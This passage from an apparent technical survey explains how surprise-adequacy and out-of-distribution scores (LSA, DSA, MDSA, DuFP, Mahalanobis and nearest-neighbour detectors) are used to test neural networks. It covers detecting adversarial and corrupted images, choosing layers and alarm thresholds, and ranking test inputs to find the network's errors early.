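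A tester could divide the angles into bins, such as left, straight and right, and treat the bins as classes. Two almost identical views of the road might then fall on either side of a bin's edge and be in different classes. The denominator would be close to zero for such views, and an ordinary view could get a very high score because of where the tester put the edge.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways of choosing test inputs in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives and Distribution Shifts*. They used LSA on steering networks but left out DSA, explaining that it relies on softmax confidence, which such networks lack. That isn't quite right, since DSA uses only the predicted class and not its probability, but steering networks don't predict a class, so DSA still can't be used on them.

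### Ambiguity and atypicality

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons to distrust a prediction. An input is *ambiguous* if its trace is about as close to a rival class as to the predicted one. It is *atypical* if few training examples of the predicted class have similar traces. The halfway trace (4, 1) is ambiguous. A trace at (−3, 1) is atypical but not very ambiguous, because it is far from A on the side away from B.

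Li and colleagues illustrate the difference between ambiguity and atypicality with two moons, an artificial dataset in which two classes form interlocking crescents on a plane. Some test points come from the same crescents and others from a shifted distribution. An ambiguity score is high for misclassified points near the boundary between the crescents but low far from it, even where there is no training data. An atypicality score is high for misclassified points far from both crescents but too low for those near the boundary. The combined score is low only on the crescents and high both in the gap between them and in the empty space around them. The example explains the idea well, but it is two-dimensional and its test points were hand-picked, so it is not evidence that real networks fail in these two ways.

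### Density from the distance to a neighbour

Both scores start from an estimate of density. Li and colleagues avoid LSA's kernels and use nearest-neighbour density estimation. To estimate the density at a point, the program expands a ball around it until the ball reaches the $k$-th nearest training trace. If the ball has radius $r_k(x)$ and there are $n$ traces with $d$ units each, the estimate is

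$$\hat f(x) = \frac{k}{n\, v_d\, r_k(x)^d},$$

where $v_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. This is the share of traces that the ball contains, divided by the ball's volume. The ball is small where traces are dense and large where they are sparse, so no one has to choose a bandwidth, although someone still has to choose $k$.

In the earlier example of a single unit with training activations 0, 1 and 2, take $k = 2$. At an activation of 1, the second-nearest trace is 1 away, so the "ball" is an interval of length 2 and the density is $2/(3 \times 2)$, or 0.33. At an activation of 5, the second-nearest trace is 4 away and the density is 0.083. The kernel estimates at these two points were 0.294 and 0.0015. Nearest-neighbour density falls much more slowly than the kernel estimate outside the data. At an activation of 50, its negative logarithm is 5.0, while LSA with a bandwidth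 of 1 is about 1,154.

Li and colleagues take the trace from the last hidden layer and rescale it to length 1, which gives a vector $z$. Rescaling removes the overall strength of the activity: (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). A familiar pattern at ten times the usual strength will therefore look ordinary. They then estimate a separate density for each class $c$, using the true labels of the training examples. To treat large and small classes alike, they use the same share $\eta$ of each class as neighbours, which gives

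$$\hat f(z \mid c) = \frac{\eta}{v_d\, r_c(z)^d}.$$

Here $r_c(z)$ is the distance from $z$ within which a share $\eta$ of the training examples in class $c$ lie. By default, $\eta$ is 0.3 divided by the square root of the total number of training examples. For Fashion-MNIST, which has 6,000 training images of clothing in each of ten classes, this gives about seven neighbours per class. One stray training example therefore can't make a new input look similar to the training data, as it can with DSA.

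### From densities to distances

Bayes' rule converts the class densities into probabilities. The probability of class $c$ is proportional to $\hat f(z \mid c)\,\pi_c$, where the prior $\pi_c$ is the class's share of the training set. Let $\hat c$ be the predicted class and $c^*$ the most probable of the others. The two scores are

$$s_{\mathrm{amb}}(z) = \frac{\hat P(c^* \mid z)}{\hat P(\hat c \mid z)}, \qquad s_{\mathrm{atyp}}(z) = \frac{1}{\hat f(z \mid \hat c)} = \frac{v_d\, r_{\hat c}(z)^d}{\eta}.$$

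The ambiguity score uses only the most probable rival class, because Li and colleagues assume that a good modern network puts most of the probability on two classes. The score can understate the risk when many rivals are plausible. If the only rival is half as probable as the predicted class, the score is 0.5 and the predicted class has a probability of 67%. With five such rivals, the score is still 0.5, but the probability is only 29%.

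In the ambiguity score, $\eta$ and $v_d$ appear in both class densities and cancel, which leaves

$$s_{\mathrm{amb}}(z) = \frac{\pi_{c^*}}{\pi_{\hat c}} \left( \frac{r_{\hat c}(z)}{r_{c^*}(z)} \right)^{d}.$$

If the classes are equally common, the ambiguity score is a ratio of neighbour distances raised to the power $d$. With one neighbour per class, the distance ratio has the same form as the modified DSA ratio, and its inverse has the same form as the trust score without filtering.

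The exponent produces enormous numbers in real networks. In a layer with 512 units, a trace that is 10% farther from its own class than from the rival has an ambiguity score of $1.1^{512}$, or about $10^{21}$. If it were twice as far, the score would be about $10^{154}$. The atypicality score contains the same power of a distance. Adding or averaging such numbers would be pointless, because a few inputs would swamp all the others. Taking logarithms turns the exponent into a multiplier:

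$$\log s_{\mathrm{amb}}(z) = d \log \frac{r_{\hat c}(z)}{r_{c^*}(z)} + \log \frac{\pi_{c^*}}{\pi_{\hat c}}.$$

The formula also implies that class frequency has little effect when there are many units. With 512 units, a rival class ten times as common as the predicted one adds 2.3 to the logarithm, the same as changing the ratio of distances by less than half a percent.

### Combining the scores

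The two logarithms still have different ranges. Li and colleagues rescale each one so that the lowest value in the test set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then take a weighted average:

$$s(z) = (1-\lambda)\,\tilde s_{\mathrm{amb}}(z) + \lambda\,\tilde s_{\mathrm{atyp}}(z).$$

In this method, called DuFP (dual-perspective feature space prioritization), testers examine the inputs with the highest combined scores first. When the classes are equally common, the rescaling also cancels $d$, so the final order depends only on the logarithms of the distances to the predicted class and to its strongest rival class.

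The default weight on atypicality is $\lambda = 0.2$. When Li and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1, intermediate values usually placed errors earliest in the ordering, and ambiguity contributed more than atypicality. For a task with 100 classes, their procedure for choosing $\lambda$ on held-out training data selected only 0.01, which they attribute to the large number of units and the small number of examples per class. They also tried replacing nearest neighbours with other density estimates, including those used in LSA (kernels), MDSA (single Gaussians) and MLSA (Gaussian mixtures). Nearest neighbours gave the best ordering in every setting, and the full method ranked first in 14 of 18 comparisons with other ways of ordering test inputs.

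The table shows the scores for the two-unit example, computed with one neighbour per class, equal priors and no rescaling of the traces to length 1. The network labels all six inputs A.

| Trace | DSA | Ambiguity | Atypicality | Combined, λ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1.2), truly B | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 0.25 | 0.11 | 6.3 | 0.55 |
| (4, 1), halfway | 0.50 | 1.00 | 25 | 0.86 |
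| (4, 3), nearer to B | 0.71 | 1.60 | 50 | 0.94 |
| (−3, 1), behind A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 101 | 0.69 |
| (2, −9), far from both | 2.50 | 0.86 | 628 | 0.92 |

DSA mixes the two ideas in a single ratio. Its numerator measures atypicality using one neighbour, and its denominator measures the distance to the rival class from that neighbour rather than from the test input. It therefore ranks (−3, 1) above both (4, 1) and (4, 3), although those two are much closer to B. The combined score reverses this order and still puts (2, −9) near the top. DSA also has no equivalent of $\lambda$, so a tester who finds that most errors occur near class boundaries can't give the boundary more weight. Neither method detects the error at (2, 1.2), which gets the lowest value in every column.

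The rescaling in DuFP makes each input's score depend on the rest of the test set. Adding a seventh input at (5.9, 1) that also gets the label A widens the range of ambiguity values, because this input is so close to B. The trace (2, −9) then scores 0.55 and ranks above (4, 3), which scores 0.52, although neither trace has changed. This is acceptable for ordering a fixed set of test inputs, but a monitor that scores one input at a time would need to fix the two ranges in advance.

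Like DSA, DuFP is restricted to classifiers. Li and colleagues say that it doesn't apply directly to networks that output continuous values or generate content, because those have no predicted class or class densities. They suggest that the underlying idea could still work for these networks, since nearby training examples provide information about the right output even when it isn't a class.

### Storage and time

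Unlike MDSA, the nearest-neighbour methods must store the training traces. The table compares the scores for the digit classifier from the 2023 article, with storage totalled over all ten digits. DSA and DuFP are assumed to use all 128 units of the layer, not only the 120 that LSA and MDSA keep.

| Score | Numbers to store | Main work for each new input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSA | about 6 million | 5,000 kernels |
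| MDSA | about 145,000 | one distance, using a 120 × 120 matrix |
| DSA | about 6.4 million | 5,000 distances, plus 45,000 more unless computed in advance |
| DuFP | about 6.4 million | 50,000 distances |

DSA's denominator depends only on the training trace $x_a$, so a program can calculate it once for every training trace and store it. For each new input, the program then searches only the predicted class. The ambiguity score and the modified DSA both measure the distance from the new input to its rivals, so they require a search of every class each time. Measuring closeness to the boundary properly therefore takes about ten times as many distance calculations in this example.

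Running time can depend more on the implementation and the choice of layers than on the formula. Weiss and colleagues rewrote DSA to process inputs in parallel batches without changing its results. On a desktop computer, the time to score 10,000 digits against 60,000 training images fell from 2 minutes 12 seconds to 4 seconds, excluding one-off preparation. LSA took 12 seconds on the same machine. On Fashion-MNIST, which has the same numbers of training and test images, Li and colleagues report 23 minutes for DSA and 13 seconds for DuFP. However, their DSA used the activations of all intermediate layers, while DuFP used those of one layer, so these times are a poor comparison of the two scores.

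Large training sets remain slow to search. DBPedia, a collection of Wikipedia entries in 14 categories, has 560,000 training texts and 70,000 test texts, which makes 39 billion pairs. DuFP took 19 minutes on it, including the time to run the network and record the traces, and DSA took more than ten hours. To save time, Jiang and colleagues compressed the activations of their image networks to 20 numbers per input and found similar performance. They also note that an approximate search could replace the exact one. Weiss and colleagues speed up DSA by using only a sample of the training traces.

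## Detecting corrupted and adversarial inputs

How well a surprise score separates abnormal inputs from normal ones depends on the kind of abnormality, the layer used for the trace, and even random variation between training runs.

### Adversarial and corrupted images

The easiest way to get thousands of abnormal inputs is to alter normal ones. An attacker or tester typically uses the network's own weights to find the barely visible change that makes an image adversarial. Kim and colleagues used five standard attacks in their 2018 experiments. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, making each pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever increases the network's error. The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps. Its BIM-A version stops as soon as the prediction changes, while BIM-B keeps going. JSMA changes only the pixels that most influence the prediction, and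 the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction.

A corrupted image has a change that could happen by accident, such as low contrast or a stray line across a digit. The change doesn't depend on the network, people can usually see it, and it may or may not cause an error. Adversarial and corrupted images both keep their original correct answer, whereas an out-of-distribution input, such as a letter given to a digit classifier, has no correct answer among those available.

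### The 2018 experiments

For each attack, Kim and colleagues made 10,000 adversarial images from the 10,000 test images of MNIST, and did the same for CIFAR-10. They computed surprise scores for the original and adversarial images. They fitted a detector to 1,000 of each using logistic regression, a standard method that converts a score into a probability, and tested it on the remaining 9,000 of each. The table shows the detector's AUROC when the score was DSA over all the units of the network.

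| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| BIM-A | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| BIM-B | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| JSMA | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| C&W | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Detection was nearly perfect on digits and much less reliable on photographs. Logistic regression on a single score either preserves or reverses the order of the inputs, so the AUROC is essentially that of the score itself. The 2,000 images used for fitting determine only whether the order is reversed and where a threshold would go.

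These figures measure how well the score separates altered images from originals, not how well it finds failures. The CIFAR-10 network classified 82.27% of the original test images correctly, so about one in six of the "normal" images was a failure. A high DSA score for such an image lowered the AUROC, even though an engineer might have found the warning useful.

For one of the steering networks, Kim and colleagues used road images with random shifts, rotations, blurring and changes of brightness. In the examples they printed, the images with higher LSA are harder for a person to recognise. These are only a few pictures, but they suggest LSA also responds to ordinary image damage.

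### The choice of layer

Testers often take the trace from the last hidden layer because they assume that deeper layers represent more meaningful features. The digit results don't support this for LSA. At each of the three earlier layers, LSA separated FGSM and BIM-B images from the originals perfectly. At the last hidden layer, the AUROC fell to 0.93 for FGSM and 0.87 for BIM-B. For C&W images, it fell from 0.996 at the pooling layer just before to 0.38 at the last hidden layer, where LSA scored them as less surprising than clean digits.

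The original digit therefore had the higher score in 62% of pairs, so an alarm based on this score would tend to go off more often for clean digits than for attacked ones. Reversing the score would raise this AUROC to 0.62 but lower the AUROC for FGSM from 0.93 to 0.07, and a defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

Oddly, the fitting step didn't reverse the score. Logistic regression can treat low scores as the warning sign, because the direction of its fit depends on which group has the higher average. In Kim and colleagues' plot, the sorted scores of the two groups cross. Most attacked digits scored low, but a minority with very high LSA may have raised the group's average.

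DSA was far less sensitive to the layer on digits. Its lowest AUROC at any layer, for any attack, was 0.97. On CIFAR-10, both scores varied widely across the network's eleven layers:

| Attack | LSA, first layer | LSA, last layer | LSA, best layer | DSA, first layer | DSA, last layer | DSA, best layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
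| BIM-A | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| BIM-B | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| JSMA | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C&W | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The last layer is a reasonable default for DSA, since only the one-step attack was much easier to detect at another layer. For LSA, no layer worked well against every attack. The layer that detected BIM-B best had an AUROC of 0.998 on that attack, but only 0.52 on BIM-A and 0.56 on C&W.

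The "best layer" columns are also optimistic, because choosing the best layer for an attack requires seeing the results for that attack first. A fair test would choose the layer using some attacks and measure the AUROC on others.

Using every unit at once doesn't solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, DSA over all units did worse than DSA at the best single layer for four of the five attacks, and for BIM-B the gap was large (0.72 against 0.90). The exception was BIM-A, where DSA scored 0.73 over all units and 0.71 at the best layer. On digits, the results for all units were within half a percentage point of those for the last hidden layer, possibly because that layer accounts for most of the distance.

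### One hundred retrained networks

Networks start training with random weights, and some layers switch units off at random during training. Two networks with the same design, data and accuracy therefore have different weights and produce different traces. Weiss and colleagues measured the effect of this randomness by training the same digit classifier 100 times and testing LSA and DSA on each copy. They tested with one set of FGSM images made for each copy and another set of digits with realistic corruptions. Like the 2018 study, theirs counted every altered image as abnormal, even those the network classified correctly.

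| Abnormal images | Score | Mean AUROC | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | DSA | 0.971 | 0.965 | 0.988 |
| Adversarial | LSA | 0.924 | 0.882 | 0.963 |
| Corrupted | DSA | 0.835 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Corrupted | LSA | 0.779 | 0.758 | 0.795 |

(The article prints 0.046 as the lowest value for DSA on adversarial images. This must be a misprint, because the highest value and the range it gives imply 0.965.)

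Both scores detected adversarial digits well. Realistic corruptions, which most systems will encounter more often, were harder to detect. With LSA, a clean digit scored higher than a corrupted one in more than a fifth of pairs. This may be partly because some corruptions barely affect the network, in which case a low surprise score is arguably correct.

On both sets, the worst DSA result was better than the best LSA result. LSA also varied more between training runs. For adversarial images, a single network could have an AUROC of 0.88 or 0.96 by chance. Differences of a few hundredths between LSA results from single networks, including many of those in the 2018 tables, are therefore weak evidence.

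Weiss and colleagues recommend computing LSA on several independently trained networks and averaging the results, which gives a better estimate of how well the method works. A company that deploys a single network still has to test LSA on that network, since the method may work poorly on it.

The kernel bandwidth affected the typical AUROC of LSA and its spread across the 100 networks. Scott's rule and the similar Silverman's rule both gave good results with little variation. These results all come from MNIST, which is small and unusually clean, so the size of the effects on other data is unknown.

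### Using less of the training set

To save time, Weiss and colleagues also tried three ways of choosing a smaller reference set.

Uniform sampling picks training inputs at random, which preserves the shape of the cloud on average. Unsurprising-first sampling computes the LSA of every training input and keeps the least surprising ones in each class, to leave out stray traces that can distort DSA. Neighbour-free sampling keeps a trace only if no trace already kept from the same class lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of it. If two traces are less than $\epsilon$ apart, removing one increases the distance from any new trace to its nearest neighbour by at most $\epsilon$, so DSA should hardly change. The drawback is that the tester cannot set the sample size directly and has to find by trial the $\epsilon$ that gives the right size.

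Using only a third of the training set reduced DSA's AUROC on adversarial images by less than 1% with uniform and neighbour-free sampling, and by less than 2% with unsurprising-first sampling. On corrupted images, uniform sampling, the simplest and fastest method, did slightly better than the other two. LSA was a little more sensitive to the reduction in training data, but still worked well with half of the training set. The more elaborate sampling methods may have had little opportunity to improve the results, because MNIST contains so little noise to remove.

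Sampling the training set reduces the running time of DSA in proportion to the sample size. On a laptop, using 10% of the training set cut the time to score 10,000 digits with LSA from 4.2 seconds to 0.8. Weiss and colleagues also wrote a faster program, which processes inputs in parallel batches and records the prediction and the trace in one run of the network instead of the two that the original program needed.

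However, parallel processing uses a lot of memory. Weiss and Tonella calculate that comparing eight parallel batches of 32 inputs with 60,000 training traces of 1,600 units each could need more than 98 gigabytes at the peak.

### When the training data are unavailable

Many people who test or deploy a network never receive its training data, which may be private, copyrighted or too large to share. A developer who can't release the data may still be able to publish the class means and covariance matrix, which *ReMaD* (2026) notes are enough for Mahalanobis detection.

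If there is no summary either, a tester can generate a substitute reference set. In *DANDI*, Somin Kim and Yoo (2025) did this with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. For each class, they generated many images with the prompt "A real image of" followed by the class name, changing the random seed each time. They ran these images through the network under test, recorded the traces, and computed LSA from them as if the images were the training set.

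Kim and Yoo tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier and on 15 of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Within each class, they ranked real test images by LSA, once with the real training data as the reference and once with the generated images. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on ImageNet. The lowest correlation was 0.71, for frogs.

The trucks show how substitute images can fail to match the training data. CIFAR-10's truck class excludes pickup trucks, but Stable Diffusion could generate them. When Kim and Yoo changed the prompt to "A real image of a big truck", the correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.82. They could make this correction because CIFAR-10 is public, which let them look up what its truck class covers. Someone without the training data may have no way to discover such a mismatch.

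The networks classified the generated images more accurately than real test images (92% against 79% for the food classes). Kim and Yoo reasonably take this as evidence that the generated images are valid, but the gap also suggests that these images are cleaner and more typical than real photographs. Ordinary real images might then seem unusual by comparison. The raw scores from the two reference sets often covered different ranges, and their distributions matched well only after rescaling. DANDI can therefore replace the training data for ranking a batch of inputs, but a monitor can't reuse an alarm threshold set with the real data.

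Kim and Yoo also damaged copies of the networks by adding random noise to some of the weights, then checked whether the most surprising test inputs revealed the damage. With 30 inputs per class, they did so for 12 of the 15 ImageNet classes when surprise was measured against the generated reference set, and for 11 when it was measured against the real one. All of these experiments used LSA, and none involved adversarial or corrupted images, so it is still unknown how well the 2018 and 2021 detectors would work with a generated reference set.

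### Detection with pretrained networks

Many developers now start from a pretrained network, which someone else has trained on a huge general collection of images, and either adapt it to their own task or use it unchanged. Their reference set is the data they have for that task. Most recent research on pretrained networks tests whether detectors can recognise images from a different source, not images that an attacker has altered.

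The Mahalanobis detector in this research differs slightly from MDSA. All classes share one covariance matrix, and the score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, whichever class the network predicts. Sharing the matrix makes it practical to use many classes with few examples each. Researchers usually report the AUROC together with the *miss rate*, the share of abnormal images that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. (The literature calls this FPR@95.)

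Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, investigated why this detector works well on some networks and badly on others. On NINCO, a set of photographs that people had checked to confirm they showed no ImageNet object, the miss rate was 31.3% with one pretrained network and 58.2% with another. The second network was more accurate on ImageNet, at 87.1% against 84.5%.

They traced the problem to the length of the traces, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared activations. The detector assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. In a Gaussian cloud with about a thousand units, nearly all traces have almost the same length, close to

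$$\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(S) + \lVert \mu \rVert^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean trace and $\operatorname{tr}(S)$ is the sum of the units' variances. On the networks where detection failed, the lengths varied far more than this, both within classes and between them. Long traces got high scores and short traces got low ones, whether or not the image was abnormal. When Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the traces of abnormal images, detection improved, and when they shortened them, it got worse.

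Because Mahalanobis detectors depend on trace length, they also often miss plain black or single-colour images, which should be the easiest abnormal images to catch. These images tend to produce weak activations, so their traces are short and look normal. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) cites failures on synthetic test images as a reason to look for detectors that rely less on the overall shape of the cloud of training traces.

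The remedy is to scale each trace to length 1, as DuFP does, before computing the means and the covariance. This consistently improved detection across 44 networks trained to classify ImageNet images.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, replaced this all-or-nothing correction with an adjustable one. They divide the trace $z$ by a power of its length:

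$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert^{\beta}}.$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the trace unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ rescales every trace to length 1. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ rescales traces of length 4 and 16 to lengths 2 and 4, which keeps part of the difference. Janiak and colleagues choose $\beta$ for each network from normal data alone, based on how many directions the traces vary in locally and how concentrated each class is along its main directions.

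### Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and confidence

*MahaVar* (2026) compares several detectors on the standard benchmarks for ImageNet classifiers. The table gives their AUROCs. The first two datasets are "near", meaning their images resemble ImageNet photographs, and the other three are "far".

| Abnormal images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, traces scaled to length 1 |
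| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSB-hard (near) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| NINCO (near) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Textures (far) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Both versions of the Mahalanobis detector beat confidence on every set, but the near sets remain difficult. On SSB-hard, the plain version missed 76% of abnormal images at the chosen threshold. Scaling the traces helped less here than Müller and Hein's results suggest. It raised the average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.879, and the average miss rate barely changed, from 48.4% to 48.9%.

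Nearest-neighbour detectors usually score an input by the distance to its *k*-th nearest trace in the reference set. In Janiak and colleagues' comparison of twelve networks, they had an average miss rate of 40.1%, compared with 52.7% for softmax confidence. A Mahalanobis detector with a well-chosen $\beta$ could do better, but the advantage depended on the network. It cut the miss rate from 47.7% to 35.8% on one vision transformer, but only from 37.0% to 35.5% on another. Müller and Hein also found that their version of the Mahalanobis detector beat nearest-neighbour detection.

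The most systematic comparison gives less reason to favour any one method. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested 22 scores on networks trained on four image collections. They used a separate network to measure how different the abnormal images were from the normal ones, and grouped them into near, middle and far sets. They identified groups of scores whose results were statistically indistinguishable from the best, rather than a single winner.

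On convolutional networks, the older type of image network that Kim and colleagues used, scores computed from the network's outputs worked best on near sets. Scores computed from the positions of the traces became more competitive as the abnormal images differed more from the training images. On vision transformers, most of the best scores measured how badly a few main directions of variation reconstruct a trace. Scaling the traces to length 1 improved the Mahalanobis detector in 93% of comparisons on one convolutional network, but the detector was still rarely in the leading group. On ImageNet, the scaled version was the best score more often than any other, but only in 34% of comparisons.

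Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier removed misclassified images from the normal group before measuring detection, so their measurement did not penalize a score for flagging ordinary errors. When they separately tested how well scores detected those errors, simple scores based on the output probabilities did best. A team that wants to catch both foreign images and wrong answers may therefore need two scores.

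### Larger networks

The choice of detector may matter less as pretrained networks improve. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares two very different detectors on DINOv3, a family of pretrained image networks, without adapting the networks or using class labels. The first is a Mahalanobis detector with a single mean and covariance for all the normal images. The second, ReSCOPED, trains a small additional network on the normal traces and uses it to check whether the density around a new trace has the slope and curvature typical of normal traces.

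| DINOv3 size and detector | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | SSB-hard against ImageNet | NINCO against ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, Mahalanobis | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Small, ReSCOPED | 0.864 | 0.617 | 0.612 |
| Base, Mahalanobis | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Base, ReSCOPED | 0.919 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Large, Mahalanobis | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |
| Large, ReSCOPED | 0.969 | 0.855 | 0.910 |

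In each column, the second collection is the normal one, and the ImageNet images come from a subset of 200 classes. To keep the detectors from using differences in resolution, Barkley and colleagues first reduced the images from the small collections, such as CIFAR, to the same low resolution. The gap between the detectors on the two harder sets averaged 0.093 with the small network and 0.005 with the large one. They found much the same with text. With BERT, an older language model, each detector did better on one of two benchmarks, and with the largest of three newer Qwen3 models the two were practically tied on both.

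Surprisingly, Mahalanobis distance can work with a single mean even when the traces of many classes form separate clusters. This may be partly because abnormal traces stand out in directions other than those that separate the classes. Janiak and colleagues found that on some networks most of the useful signal came from directions in which normal traces hardly vary, and Mahalanobis distance gives those directions the most weight.

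"Abnormal" has a narrower meaning here than in the 2018 experiments. A high score means that an image differs from the data for the current task, although a network pretrained on a vast collection has probably already processed many images like those in CIFAR-100.

### Setting an alarm threshold

People often have to set a monitor's threshold without abnormal examples, but normal data are enough to control the rate of false alarms. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to do this for a nearest-neighbour detector. The program scales every reference trace to length 1 and measures the distance from each one to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. To flag about 5% of normal inputs with 1,000 reference traces, it uses the 950th smallest distance as the threshold. It flags any new input whose distance to its *k*-th nearest reference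 trace exceeds this threshold. The procedure does not measure how many abnormal inputs the monitor will miss.

### Attacks on newer networks

Vision transformers remain vulnerable to adversarial images. A transformer calculates how much weight, or attention, to give each part of an image when it processes the other parts. In *Protego*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial images shift this attention to different regions, and trained a detector to recognise the shift. Its AUROC was above 0.95 for all six attacks they tested on three pretrained transformers. Other detectors compare graphs of the connections between active units. But an attacker who knows which detector is in use can often defeat it, as *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) found for detectors that measure distances between traces.

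## Finding the inputs a model gets wrong

Most inputs to a network are ordinary data that nobody has altered. A company with 10,000 new photographs and the budget to label 500 wants those 500 to include as many of the network's errors as possible. If surprise predicts failure on ordinary data, the company can label the most surprising photographs first. This is useful only if surprise predicts errors better than the network's own confidence, which takes almost no computation to obtain.

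### Measuring how early failures appear

Researchers compare such orderings with the average percentage of fault detection (APFD), a measure from conventional software testing. If a test set has $N$ inputs, and the network's $M$ failures are at positions $t_1, \dots, t_M$ in the ordering, then

$$\mathrm{APFD} = 1 - \frac{t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N}.$$

Suppose a network fails on two of ten inputs. If the failures come first in the ordering, at positions 1 and 2, the APFD is 1 − 3/20 + 1/20 = 0.90. If they come last, at positions 9 and 10, it is 1 − 19/20 + 1/20 = 0.10. A random order averages 0.5. Most studies multiply these values by 100, as does the rest of this section.

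APFD is closely related to AUROC. If $q$ is the share of inputs that fail, the formula can be rearranged as

$$\mathrm{APFD} = \frac{q}{2} + (1-q)\,\mathrm{AUROC},$$

where AUROC is the chance that a random failure comes before a random correct answer. On a single network and test set, the two measures therefore rank methods in the same order. Across networks, APFD can mislead, because its highest possible value is $1 - q/2$. When 80% of inputs fail, even a perfect ordering only reaches 60.

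APFD also counts every wrong answer as a separate fault. If one mislabelled batch of training images causes 200 errors, finding them all counts as finding 200 faults, although a developer would only need to correct the labels in that batch.

### Accuracy falls as surprise rises

In 2018, Kim and colleagues sorted the ordinary test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 by surprise. They measured accuracy on the least surprising images, then kept adding more surprising ones. They repeated this starting with the most surprising images, and again with random sets of the same sizes. Accuracy was lower when the sets included more surprising images. This is evidence that surprise has some relation to failure, but they plotted the results without a summary statistic and did not plot the same curves for confidence.

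In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Question Answering*, Seah Kim and Yoo looked for the same relation in text. Their network takes a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, then picks out the words in the paragraph that answer the question. To get traces of equal length, they averaged the activations over all the words of the paragraph. They used 87,599 training questions as the reference set and scored 10,570 test questions.

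On random samples of 100 questions, the network gave exactly the right answer about 45% of the time. It did so only 27% of the time on the 100 questions with the highest Mahalanobis surprise, and 31% of the time on the 100 with the highest LSA. Someone labelling the 100 questions chosen by Mahalanobis surprise would find 73 failures, compared with about 55 in a random sample. Kim and Yoo conclude that every version they tried can select difficult questions, but one version of LSA, which used a quarter of the layer's output, did no better than chance (44.0% against 44.35%).

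Surprise did not separate right answers from wrong ones well over the whole test set. The average LSA was −158.4 for right answers and −152.8 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of about 24 in each group. If both groups were normally distributed, the AUROC would be only about 0.57. The difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³), but that mostly reflects the large number of questions. The network also answered only 52% of its training questions correctly, so the reference set contained many failures.

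### Skipping labels for driving images

Labels are especially expensive for the Hyundai network that led to MDSA, because it assigns a class to every pixel and someone has to outline every object by hand. Kim and colleagues estimated in 2020, using Google Cloud's public prices, that labelling one second of video would cost roughly $300 to $600 if three people worked on each frame.

They measured the network's performance by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and labelled regions divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For each class in an image, they compared the IoU with the average surprise (MDSA) of a sample of the pixels the network had assigned to that class. The rank correlation between MDSA and IoU was between −0.46 and −0.72 for lanes, road markings, road surface and vehicles, so the network tended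 to do worse on more surprising images. The correlation was only −0.22 for "void", a catch-all class for the dark areas beyond the road. The most surprising images tended to show complicated shadows, several vehicles, or strong headlights at night, while the least surprising showed mostly bare road.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a team that leaves the least surprising images unlabelled and assumes the network got them right. When the team skipped up to half of the images, fewer than 5% of the skipped ones had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings. This threshold is lenient, and more of the skipped images fell below stricter ones. With 40% skipped, the average vehicle IoU in the skipped images was almost 0.9.

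This is good evidence that a team can label fewer images this way, but weaker evidence that it needs surprise to do so, because Kim and colleagues did not compare their method with skipping images at random or with using the softmax probabilities that the network computes for every pixel. The method also has a dangerous gap, because it computes vehicle surprise only from pixels that the network labels as vehicle. If the network misses a car completely, the image may get no vehicle score.

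Kim and colleagues also tested whether surprising images are more useful than random ones for further training. Adding 1,675 high-surprise images raised the vehicle IoU from 0.383 to 0.433, and adding the same number of random images raised it to 0.425. With 5,025 images, the random ones did slightly better (0.442 against 0.439). Each result comes from a single training run, so these differences may be noise.

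### Confidence does better

DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2020, orders inputs by the chance that two labels drawn at random from the network's output probabilities would differ:

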